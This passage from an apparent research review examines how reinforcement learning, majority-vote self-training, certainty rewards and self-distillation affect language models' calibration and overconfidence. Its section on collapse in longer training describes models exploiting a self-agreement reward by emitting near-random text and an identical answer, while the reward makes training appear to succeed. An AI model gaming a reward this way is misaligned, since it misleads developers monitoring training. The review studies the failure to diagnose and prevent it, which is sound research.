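Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. They used five question-answering tests and four ways of asking the models how confident they were. The models usually reported more than 85% confidence, even when they were wrong. This was close to their accuracy on the easier tests, where all four scored above 90%, but far above it on SimpleQA, where all four scored below 40%.

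ECE therefore mostly measured how hard the test was. Across the five tests, Gemini's accuracy and ECE had a correlation of −1, as they would if its confidence were fixed. The correlation was weaker for Claude, at −0.69, and Claude was the best calibrated of the four models overall.

The team then varied how long Claude and o3-mini could reason. Averaged over all the tests, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, going from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, more reasoning hardly improved accuracy, because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, and ECE rose. The abstract's statement that models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning" is true of cases like SimpleQA but not of the average.

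The questions that a model got wrong at every setting are more telling. Accuracy on these is zero by construction, so ECE equals average confidence, which rose between the lowest and highest settings by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. More reasoning made o3-mini noticeably more confident in answers that remained wrong. The same kind of harm appeared in the AIME experiment of Ma and colleagues, where confidence in wrong answers rose as average performance improved. Here the cause is extra computation at test time, since the models were not trained between the two measurements.

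The three studies of released models contradict each other less than their titles suggest. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than the chat model it replaces and still be badly overconfident, particularly on facts it doesn't know. Mei and colleagues include no model without reasoning training, so their results can't show whether that training improved or worsened calibration.

Even in studies that do include such a model, it is hard to identify the cause. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 differ in much more than a reward for correct answers, and Zeng and colleagues note that R1 isn't a direct continuation of V3. The distilled models learned from text written by a model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning, so the "before" measurement already included some of the effects of reinforcement learning. Even in the two closest pairs, each developer chose its own data and training settings,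 and there is only one model of each kind. On the effect of the reward, I trust the experiments by Ma and colleagues and by Damani and colleagues more, although they used small models and short training runs. Because of Skywork and DeepCoder, I wouldn't assume that the results of those experiments hold for every training recipe.

### From GPT-4 to current models

Concern about this effect is older than RLVR. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included two plots of the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely, but they matched much less closely after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Mei and colleagues cite the pretrained model's ECE as 0.7, but they probably mean 0.7%, or 0.007, because they describe it as lower than that of every model they tested. The plots are evidence about a different training method,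 in which the reward came from a model of human preferences, not from a checker. Confidence was also measured as the probability of an answer option, with no long chain of reasoning before it.

The released models in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025. Their makers have since replaced them with more accurate ones, so the old models' ECE values are not a reliable guide to 2026 models. Higher accuracy alone would lower ECE, as it did in the controlled experiments, without making the models any better at detecting their mistakes.

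A current model's calibration score, such as its calibration error on the very hard expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, would be useful to its users but would be little evidence of how the reward affected it. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require testing the same model from just before that stage with the same prompts, and comparing AUROC and average confidence in wrong answers as well as ECE.

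## Self-training when the model judges its own success

STaR and RLVR need an answer key or some other way to check solutions. Many problems have neither, so some researchers let the model judge its own solutions. They count a solution as a success if its answer matches the majority of the model's samples, or if the model gave it a high probability. This can raise accuracy a lot, because common and confident answers are right more often than others. But it also rewards confidence itself, so the narrowing of the model's outputs, which is a side effect when the checker is correct, becomes the objective.

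### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a model answers a problem ten times. Six solutions end in 52, three in 48 and one in 50, and the correct answer is 48. The majority vote makes 52 the label, so the six solutions ending in 52 get a reward of 1 and the other four get 0. In GRPO, each solution ending in 52 then has an advantage of 0.82, and each of the others, including the three correct ones, has −1.22. If the rewards were based on the correct answer instead, each correct solution would have an advantage of 1.53 and each wrong one −0.65.

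He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for the next step. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ gives it

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

Repeating this with $\beta=1$, and measuring drift from the latest model each time, gives these probabilities:

| Update | Majority reward: 52 (wrong) | Majority reward: 48 (correct) | Checker: 52 (wrong) | Checker: 48 (correct) |
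|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

A single gradient step covers only part of each update, so real training takes longer. A penalty for moving away from the original model would stop the wrong answer's rise at 0.80, but only because the penalty's weight, $\beta$, is large here. At the small weights common in practice, it would hardly slow the rise.

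Under the majority reward, the share of samples answering 52, which is wrong, rises from 0.60 to 0.97. The average reward rises by the same amount, so a developer who watches only the reward would think training was going well. Drawing more samples doesn't help if the wrong answer is the more probable one. If a model is right 40% of the time on a question with two possible answers, its majority answer is correct 25% of the time with 11 samples and 2% with 101.

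He and colleagues prove that this kind of training ends with all the probability on the initial majority answer. But they assume the majority answer never changes, so the proof doesn't rule out that practice on other problems would correct a wrong majority answer.

An outside check breaks the loop because its result doesn't depend on how often the model gives an answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds such a check to majority voting, so that evidence from a tool can displace a common wrong answer. A program can sometimes check an answer without an answer key, by running a test suite, verifying a formal proof or evaluating a proposed solution to an arithmetic puzzle.

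### Large gains from majority votes

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the test problems without the answers. For each problem, the model wrote 64 solutions, the most common answer became the label, and GRPO trained the model on 32 of the solutions. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA. On MATH-500, training on the true answers gave close to the same accuracy.

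On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 26% accuracy, with responses averaging 2,339 tokens, near the limit of 3,072. After training, its accuracy was 71% and its responses averaged 624 tokens. Part of what it learned was probably to stop once it had an answer, so some of the gain may have little to do with better reasoning.

The majority label for AIME was initially right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When the label was wrong, most of the model's wrong answers still differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0, because they were so scattered. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the samples.

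This figure makes the training signal look better than it is. Suppose ten samples contain one wrong answer twice and eight other wrong answers once each. Eight of the ten rewards are correct, but only the two solutions that share a wrong answer get a positive advantage, at +2 each. The rest get −0.5. High reward accuracy therefore mainly means that no wrong answer dominates the samples yet, and it doesn't prevent one from doing so later.

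These accuracy results also limit how well sample agreement can be calibrated. On AIME, the majority label was rarely right more than half the time during training. If agreement approached 1, as it is trained to do, it would exceed accuracy by about 0.5.

However, training on true answers also raises agreement, so higher agreement alone does not show that training has gone wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that a Qwen3-4B model trained on true answers gave its own majority answer nearly as often as one trained to do so. It also finds that methods without labels achieve most of the accuracy gain that comes from training with labels.

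### Collapse in longer training

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran majority-vote training for longer and on more problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three problem sets, with 32 samples per problem, and tested it on unseen AIME and AMC problems. When trained on the MATH training set or on older AIME problems, its peak accuracy matched that of training with true answers. When trained on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the level that training with true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed.

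The collapse came as the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This policy is optimal under a majority reward because identical answers always match the majority.

For such a model, sample agreement would be close to 1 and accuracy close to 0, so ECE would approach its maximum. Sequence probability over the whole response would be low, because the text before the answer is nearly random. A developer monitoring token entropy for signs of overconfidence would see the model appear to become less certain.

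Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to stop training at the peak, which they found using 1% of the DAPO problems with their true answers. This relies on an outside checker again. The second was to take the majority labels from the original model and keep them fixed, which gave stable training and about the same accuracy. *Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise reports less collapse when the reward doesn't come from the current model. Fixed labels prevent the model's later errors from changing the labels it trains on, but they don't correct labels that were wrong from the start. The third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, where majorities are more often right. This delayed the collapse considerably.

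Training was more stable on a small test set, the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Accuracy stayed high, but the model's samples eventually agreed on a single answer to nearly every problem, so their agreement no longer indicated which answers were doubtful.

### Rewarding certainty directly

Other methods skip the vote and reward the model for being certain. One reward is low entropy, averaged over the $|y|$ tokens of a response:

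$$r(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Another, called self-certainty, averages the KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's next-token distribution. It is high when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens.

He and colleagues compared five such rewards on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on DAPO:

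| Reward | How training failed |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole response | Responses became very short |
| Low average token entropy | Repetitive text |
| High average log-probability | Repetitive text |

The probability reward favours short responses because a product of token probabilities shrinks as the response gets longer. Averaging over tokens removes this bias but lets the model raise its score by padding the response with predictable text.

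Training on majority answers at first matched or beat training on true answers, but its performance then declined. The team varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, and nearly every setting eventually failed. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

They also trained the model on 25 MATH-500 problems one at a time, rewarding average log-probability. After 100 passes, its greedy answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model kept its original answer and became more confident in it.

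Training on one problem can still correct a wrong majority answer on another. The team trained on six problems where the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong, and two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. But these two had already improved when the model trained on them directly, so they were unusually easy to correct. The result doesn't show how often such corrections happen.

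In one case, rewarding certainty seems to have improved calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) rewards a large gap between the probabilities of the top two answer tokens, and reports better calibration with no loss of accuracy on school arithmetic and fairly easy multiple-choice questions. A general rise in confidence can improve calibration on easy tests like these and worsen it on hard ones, as it probably did for Qwen-3-4B under STaR.

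### Keeping other answers in play

Training can resist collapse by including an exploration term, meaning any term that keeps probability spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how strong this term must be for a single problem with $n$ possible answers. In their simplest case, the reward is the chance that another sample agrees, and an exploration term of strength $c$ pulls the model towards giving every answer the same probability. If $c$ is below $1/n$, the answer that starts out most probable almost always takes over. If $c$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$, the model always ends up with all answers equally likely. Between these limits, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities.

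With ten answers, the limits are 0.10 and 0.28. At $c=0.05$, the winning answer settles at a probability of 95%, whether it began at 30% or 90% and whether or not it is correct. Agreement among samples then gives no information about which problems the model was originally uncertain about. Agreement is equally uninformative in the only other stable state, where the probability is spread evenly over the answers.

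This kind of exploration also preserves the ranking of the answers, so it can't turn a correct minority answer into the majority. It can keep that answer among the samples, where an outside checker could find it. Hwang and Hwang added a bonus for rare answers to majority-vote training on MATH-500. The bonus prevented collapse and raised pass@32, but lowered pass@1.

### Learning confidence from agreement

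*TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration most directly. Its models state their confidence after each answer. Training rewards the answer by majority vote and the confidence by a Brier score, which needs a substitute target because the true outcome is unknown.

They compared two confidence targets. Under the majority-label target, an answer's confidence should be 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise. Under the frequency target, it should equal the share of samples that reached that answer. In the earlier example, training on the majority label would teach the model to state a confidence of 1 in the wrong answer, 52, while training on the frequency would teach it to state 0.6.

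The frequency target can also drift towards 1 as majority training raises agreement among the samples. To slow this, Zhang and colleagues take the frequencies from a running average that starts with the original model's answers and moves 1% towards the current model's answers after each pass. After ten passes, 90% of the target still comes from the original model, so the model in effect learns to output how much its samples agreed before self-training made them less varied.

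These are the results for Qwen3-8B, trained on each test set without its answers. NQ is a set of factual questions.

| Test | Measure | Original model | Majority-label target | Frequency target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | ECE | 0.338 | 0.249 | 0.168 |
| AMC | AUROC | 0.651 | 0.735 | 0.844 |
| AIME 2024 | ECE | 0.753 | 0.450 | 0.120 |
| AIME 2024 | AUROC | 0.642 | 0.744 | 0.882 |
| NQ | ECE | 0.873 | 0.751 | 0.190 |
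| NQ | AUROC | 0.624 | 0.553 | 0.752 |
| HotpotQA | ECE | 0.822 | 0.847 | 0.330 |
| HotpotQA | AUROC | 0.596 | 0.553 | 0.798 |

The frequency target worked much better on all four tests, with similar or higher accuracy. The majority-label target made ranking worse on the factual questions. On HotpotQA, it left the model with 14% accuracy and an average confidence probably near 0.99.

The frequency target still left an ECE of 0.330 on HotpotQA. Accuracy was only 15%, so most of this error must be overconfidence, which would be expected if the samples often give the same wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that their objective stays close to the ideal one when answer frequency is close to the probability of being correct. The theorem does not show that this holds when the majority answer is wrong.

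When they kept only the majority reward for answers, accuracy held up but calibration was much worse than with the full method. Their main comparison includes four other ways to estimate confidence without labels, but omits the simplest, which is to report how often the original model's samples agree. Including it would show how much the training adds to the information already in the samples.

### Confidence in the reasoning

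The answer a model gives most often can come from bad reasoning even when it is correct. In *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) sampled solutions to GPQA questions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had a stronger model, o4-mini, check the reasoning. Solutions whose answers agreed with many other samples often contained wrong reasoning, including some that reached the right answer. Solutions had fewer errors when Llama itself judged their reasoning correct with high confidence.

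Their method, CORE-PO, therefore asks the model whether its reasoning is true, either as a whole or one statement at a time. It multiplies the model's confidence in the reasoning by its confidence in the answer, then trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring of two or more solutions. Averaging over statements can hide a fatal error. Four statements at 0.9 and one at 0.2 average 0.76, although the solution fails if the low-scoring statement is false.

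On GPQA, CORE-PO reached 35.5% accuracy with Llama and 37.5% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 33.7% and 34.3% for training on majority agreement. On hard MATH problems, it scored half a point lower than majority agreement with Llama and the same with Qwen. CORE-PO checks more of each solution, but it still relies on the model to judge its own work. If the model assigns high confidence to a false step, CORE-PO rewards that step, and nothing in the training lowers that confidence afterwards.

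### Self-revision without training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, report that overconfidence grows when a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers. This is weak evidence about training, because most of their conditions left the model's weights unchanged. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat, from 2023, and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. They prompted each model to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and then to give feedback and revise over several rounds. They measured confidence from token probabilities.

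With the basic prompt, Llama-2's ECE rose over the rounds to just under 0.7. Its accuracy fell at the same time, so some of the rise came from worse answers rather than higher confidence. The DeepSeek model had a high ECE from the start.

The researchers also fine-tuned both models, using a self-correction dataset from earlier work rather than solutions the models had just produced and selected. Compared with the basic prompt alone, fine-tuning improved both accuracy and ECE for Llama-2. For the DeepSeek model, it gave the lowest accuracy of any condition and one of the highest ECEs. The researchers suggest that the data suited the weaker model better.

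They then tested when to rescale the model's probabilities to correct its confidences. They say in the abstract that correcting after every round works best, but in the introduction they say that correcting once, after the last round, is best. Their results support the introduction. A single correction at the end gave a markedly lower ECE, while correcting after every round left it relatively high.

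## Learning from solutions written with the answer in view

Self-distillation builds on the original STaR, which gave the model the correct answer as a hint. One copy of a model, the teacher, is given the correct solution, and another copy, the student, learns to write as the teacher would without being given the solution. The student's reasoning usually becomes shorter and less hesitant, and it often becomes less accurate on unfamiliar mathematics problems. There is less evidence on whether the student's confidence also becomes less reliable.

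### How the teacher trains the student

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, study a version called SDPO, which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in 2026. The student first writes a solution $y$ to problem $x$. The teacher then reads the problem, the correct solution $c$ and the student's text so far, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces the gap between the two distributions at each token:

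$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\big)$$

Only the student's weights change. Unlike GRPO, this method gives the student a separate target at every token. But the target depends on $c$, which the student won't be given after training. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) calls matching such a teacher "structurally ill-posed".

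Suppose that, at a point where the student might stop to check a step, it writes "Wait" with probability 0.20. The teacher, which can compare the step with the solution, would write it with probability 0.02. Training moves the student towards 0.02. On a similar step in a new problem, the student will then write "Wait" as rarely as the teacher did, even though it has no solution to compare the step with.

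A teacher that reacted just as strongly to mistakes would do less harm. Suppose such steps are right 70% of the time, and the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.02 after a right step and 0.98 after a wrong one. A student that can't tell the two apart should hesitate about 30% of the time. Under the formula above, the student's optimal probability of "Wait" is 0.17, which is too low. Swapping the two distributions inside the KL term raises it to 0.31, the teacher's average. (Kim and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise.) But *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), an audit of three sizes of Qwen3, finds that a teacher with the solution can solve hard problems but doesn't reliably recognise the student's errors. Such a teacher can remove doubt after right steps without adding enough after wrong ones.

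### What happens to expressions of doubt

Kim and colleagues first measured how seeing a solution changes a model's writing. They used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 100 mathematics problems that it solved between 12.5% and 50% of the time. They counted ten words: wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe, actually, alternatively, seems, might, likely and check. These were among the most common signs of doubt that GPT-5 picked out in 9,600 solutions by eight models.

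| What the model saw besides the problem | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Uncertainty words | Words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The solution without its "thinking" part | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| The model's own rewrite of the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The count fell by a factor of about 21 between the first and last rows. Shorter responses account for a factor of seven, and a lower rate per token (the last column, calculated from the other two) for a factor of three. The most surprising result is in the second row, where the model had a short write-up of the solution in view and was right far more often, but hesitated almost as much. Hesitation fell mainly when the model had detailed reasoning to follow.

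The guided text was also more predictable. Average token entropy fell from 0.385 without a solution to 0.218 with the full solution. Without a solution, the uncertainty words had an average entropy of 1.34, so the model tends to write them where it spreads probability over several possible next tokens.

### Fine-tuning on two sets of correct solutions

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on 800 of its own correct responses, written either without a solution in view (unguided) or with the full solution in view (guided). The table gives accuracy in per cent:

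| Training data | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| 800 unguided responses | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| 800 guided responses | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, points out that one problem moves an AIME24 score by more than three points, and that changing the random seed can move it by fifteen. The drop to 51.04 is therefore negligible, but the drop to 20.21 is equivalent to losing ten problems, and the other three tests show the same collapse.

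Every response in both sets is correct, so a filter for correct answers would accept them all. The damage must come from how the guided responses reach their answers. They hesitate less than the unguided responses, but they also average about 2,000 tokens rather than about 12,000, so training on them teaches the model to stop early. They may also take steps that would be hard to find without the solution.

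An earlier experiment by most of the same researchers removes one of these explanations by showing that the damage can occur even when models don't see the answer. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) told models to reason without expressing doubt, but showed them no solutions, and then fine-tuned each model on 800 correct responses it had written this way. AIME24 accuracy fell in all five models, including from 50.0% to 30.0% in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 80.0% to 43.3% in the 32-billion-parameter one. However, the instruction probably also shortened the responses, and it limited the training set to problems that the model could solve without hesitating.

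### Self-distillation compared with GRPO

In the main experiment, Kim and colleagues trained models with GRPO or SDPO on about 14,000 mathematics problems and tested them on others. Qwen3-8B appears twice, with its thinking mode on and off:

| Model | Uncertainty words, GRPO | Uncertainty words, SDPO | AIME24 accuracy, GRPO | AIME24 accuracy, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Rose | Fell | 54.7% → 56.0% | Fell by about 40% |
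| Qwen3-8B, thinking | Fell | Fell further | Roughly stable | Fell by about 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | Rose | Fell | Large gain | 25% → 23% |

SDPO also reduced AIME24 accuracy by 46% in Qwen3-1.7B and left OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model from a different developer, below its starting level. SDPO did less harm when the teacher saw the solution without the thinking part.

The increases in uncertainty words under GRPO are evidence that rewarding correct answers doesn't always suppress doubt. GRPO reinforces "wait" if solutions that contain it are correct more often than those that don't, whereas SDPO rewards similarity to a teacher that has less need to check its work. In Qwen3-8B with thinking on, GRPO removed uncertainty words with little loss in performance, so some of them were probably unnecessary.

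Entropy followed a similar pattern to expressions of doubt, with one exception. GRPO raised entropy from 0.378 to 0.401 in the DeepSeek model and from 0.100 to 0.291 in Qwen3-8B without thinking. SDPO lowered it to 0.248 in the DeepSeek model but left it almost unchanged in Qwen3-8B, at 0.099, so fewer expressions of doubt don't always come with lower entropy. The increases under GRPO contrast with the sharp falls that Cui and colleagues measured. One possible reason is that Kim and colleagues used a looser upper limit on updates (0.28 instead of the usual 0.2), which lets rare tokens gain probability faster.

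### Whether the missing words cause the loss

To test whether suppressing uncertainty words lowers accuracy, Kim and colleagues penalised those words during GRPO. Whenever one of the ten words appeared, they replaced its advantage $A_t$ with $\min(A_t,-0.5)$, which made the word less likely even when the solution was correct. The DeepSeek model's responses became shorter and its accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO.

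This shows that discouraging these words can do damage. The loss of doubt may not be the cause, because "check" and "alternatively" also introduce useful work, and the responses got shorter here too. Penalising ten neutral words of similar frequency would help to separate these effects.

Restoring the words doesn't reliably restore accuracy. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-1.7B by self-distillation and then repeated the training without the teacher's signal on some of the tokens:

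| Training | Uncertainty words per 1,000 tokens | AIME25 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 10.3 | 38.1% |
| Self-distillation on all tokens | 7.9 | 33.9% |
| Skipping the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy | 9.8 | 31.4% |
| Skipping the 50% of tokens with the highest entropy | 10.7 | 33.9% |

The last model hesitated at least as often as the original but was no more accurate than the one trained on all tokens. Peng and colleagues suggest that skipping the uncertain tokens also removed useful corrections. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they told the teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible. The teacher used uncertainty words about twice as often, at 10 per 1,000 tokens, but the student still became much less accurate. The drop in uncertainty words may be partly a cause of the lower accuracy and partly a symptom of copying reasoning that depends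 on the solution.

### Few problems or many

Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO improved accuracy and shortened responses in science, tool use and programming. Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast with mathematics to task coverage, the range of problems in training. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, and the test questions come from the same types. In programming, the same 131 problems are used for training and testing, but the test adds hidden checks.

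They tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems and shortened responses by up to a factor of eight. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's. On AIME24 and MATH-500, which contain different problems, GRPO did better as its training set grew. SDPO did worst after training on the smallest sets and remained below the original model even with the full set.

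So a model can stop expressing doubt on problems it has practised without doing worse on them, but it also expresses less doubt on problems where it still needs to. Similarly, narrowing can be harmless on familiar problems and cause overconfidence on others. However, the experiment varies the number of problems rather than the number of types, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

### Other attempts to reproduce the effect

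Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found the same loss of accuracy in five Qwen3 and OLMo models, whose average accuracy on three mathematics competitions fell by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. In a control that changed only whether the teacher was given the solution, an 8-billion-parameter teacher raised Qwen3-1.7B's average from 37.2% to 39.2% without the solution and lowered it to 35.0% with it. The harm therefore comes from giving the teacher the solution rather than from learning from a teacher.

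With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per response, the self-distilled models did about as well as the originals or better. With a limit of 32,000 or more, they did worse, because only the originals used the extra tokens. The self-distilled models also wrote fewer words of checking, backtracking and hedging per token, so their shorter responses don't explain the whole drop in those words.

The number of uncertainty words doesn't always change in the same direction, however. Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Purified OPSD*, trained Qwen3-8B and the same DeepSeek model that Kim and colleagues used. Uncertainty words dropped sharply in Qwen3-8B, but in the DeepSeek model "Wait" rose from 34,000 to 83,000 occurrences across the test responses, while other markers declined. Accuracy fell in both models. Shen and colleagues interpret the increase in "Wait" as degenerate repetition, which would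 look like more doubt in a simple word count.

Self-distillation can also raise mathematics scores when the student trains with thinking off and the teacher has it on. In this setup, Peng and colleagues' model improved from 38.1% to 42.2% on AIME25. According to *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, such gains depend on the teacher's thinking mode, and teachers that see only the problem often do as well as those that also see the solution.

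### Measured confidence after self-distillation

Uncertainty words would be evidence about calibration if they appeared more often in wrong solutions than in right ones, but the totals don't show whether they do. In their earlier paper, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 examine corrections that four reasoning models made without a visible error to prompt them. On average, the reasoning had gone wrong in only 24.4% of these cases. If a model writes "wait" equally often in right and wrong solutions, the word doesn't warn users of mistakes, and the model could drop most uses of it without getting worse at signalling them.

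Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, a different team from the one behind TTCL, measured stated confidence directly. They tested SDPO and a related method, SDFT, whose teacher sees an expert demonstration. Each cell gives the original model, then SDFT, then SDPO:

| Model and task | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 31.0%, 49.1%, 80.6% | 0.897, 0.972, 0.935 | 0.587, 0.481, 0.129 |
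| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 64.7%, 67.6%, 66.2% | 0.971, 0.996, 0.973 | 0.324, 0.320, 0.311 |
| OLMo-3-7B, science | 33.8%, 45.2%, 63.0% | 0.831, 0.882, 0.949 | 0.493, 0.430, 0.319 |
| OLMo-3-7B, tool use | 54.4%, 67.6%, 68.0% | 0.911, 0.981, 0.985 | 0.367, 0.305, 0.305 |

In all eight of Zhang and colleagues' self-distillation comparisons, confidence rose but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them shrank. ECE and the Brier score also fell in all eight. These results contradict the paper's claim that self-distillation makes overconfidence worse and widens the gap between confidence and accuracy. In the same experiments, SDPO had a lower ECE than GRPO in three of four cases.

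One simple explanation for the rise in confidence is that the teacher's context in their setup contains a stated confidence near 1.0, which the student learns to imitate. Developers also tend to choose contexts that help the teacher solve problems. If a teacher with a demonstration solves 95% of problems and the student solves half without one, confidence that matches the teacher's accuracy is far too high for the student.

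Zhang and colleagues measure ranking by how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with no credit for ties. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, this rate fell from 0.396 to 0.085 under SDFT. Most pairs were probably ties, since confidence averaged 0.996. A rate of 0.085 means AUROC was at most 0.54, even with half credit for ties. The rate rose in most of the other comparisons.

Self-distillation improves accuracy on tasks like these. In mathematics, where it often lowers accuracy, overconfidence would grow unless confidence fell at least as much. Kim and colleagues' results don't show whether it did, because they measured words and entropy rather than stated confidence or sample agreement. The closest evidence is a test on unfamiliar questions. After SDFT on tool use, Qwen3-8B answered 36.7% of chemistry questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.599. The original model answered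 31.0% of the science questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.587. If the two test sets are the same, ECE rose slightly while accuracy improved by nearly six points, so the model's confidence must have risen more than its accuracy.

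## Correcting confidence after training

A trained model can be overconfident for two reasons. Training may have destroyed the information about which answers are wrong, or the model may still have that information but its stated confidence reflects it poorly. In the second case, adjusting the stated confidence after training should be enough. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation, because several other measures separate a trained model's right answers from its wrong ones better than its stated confidence does. But a correction fitted to one kind of problem often works poorly on another.

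A high AUROC after correction, or a Brier score lower than that of a constant forecast of the model's accuracy, is better evidence than a low ECE that the model's confidence still carries information about which answers are correct. A low ECE doesn't show this, because the constant forecast also has a low ECE.

### Temperature scaling

The standard correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues studied in their 2017 paper on neural networks. It divides the model's logits by a single number $T$ before turning them into probabilities. For a yes/no confidence $c$, this means dividing the log-odds:

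$$c_T=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. With $T=2$, the odds become their square root, 3 to 1, which is a confidence of 0.75. A confidence of 0.8 becomes 0.67. Both numbers move towards 0.5, but their order stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change. (This holds when the scaling applies to one confidence score per answer. Rescaling every token in a solution can change the order.)

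Yeom and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their STaR models. They chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on 500 labelled MATH test problems and measured the result on the rest:

| Model | STaR, ECE | STaR, ECE after scaling | Original model, ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.838 | 0.515 | 0.516 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.382 | 0.344 | 0.315 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.494 | 0.381 | 0.384 |
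| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.124 | 0.102 | 0.074 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.273 | 0.154 | 0.093 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.179 | 0.117 | 0.121 |

Qwen-3-4B is the clearest case of a model becoming overconfident under STaR even as it got better at ranking its answers. Scaling its confidence with one fitted number removed about two thirds of the calibration error that STaR had added. Scaling also reduced the high ECE of the Qwen-3-1.7B model trained with EpiCaR, from 0.297 to 0.079.

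Temperature scaling can't move a confidence across 0.5, because dividing the log-odds by a temperature doesn't change their sign. Llama-3-1B was right 3% of the time, with an average confidence of at least 0.8. If nearly all its confidences were above 0.5, no temperature could bring its ECE much below 0.47. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the log-odds, could lower the average confidence to 3%. But the model's AUROC was 0.491, so its confidence still wouldn't help a user find the few right answers.

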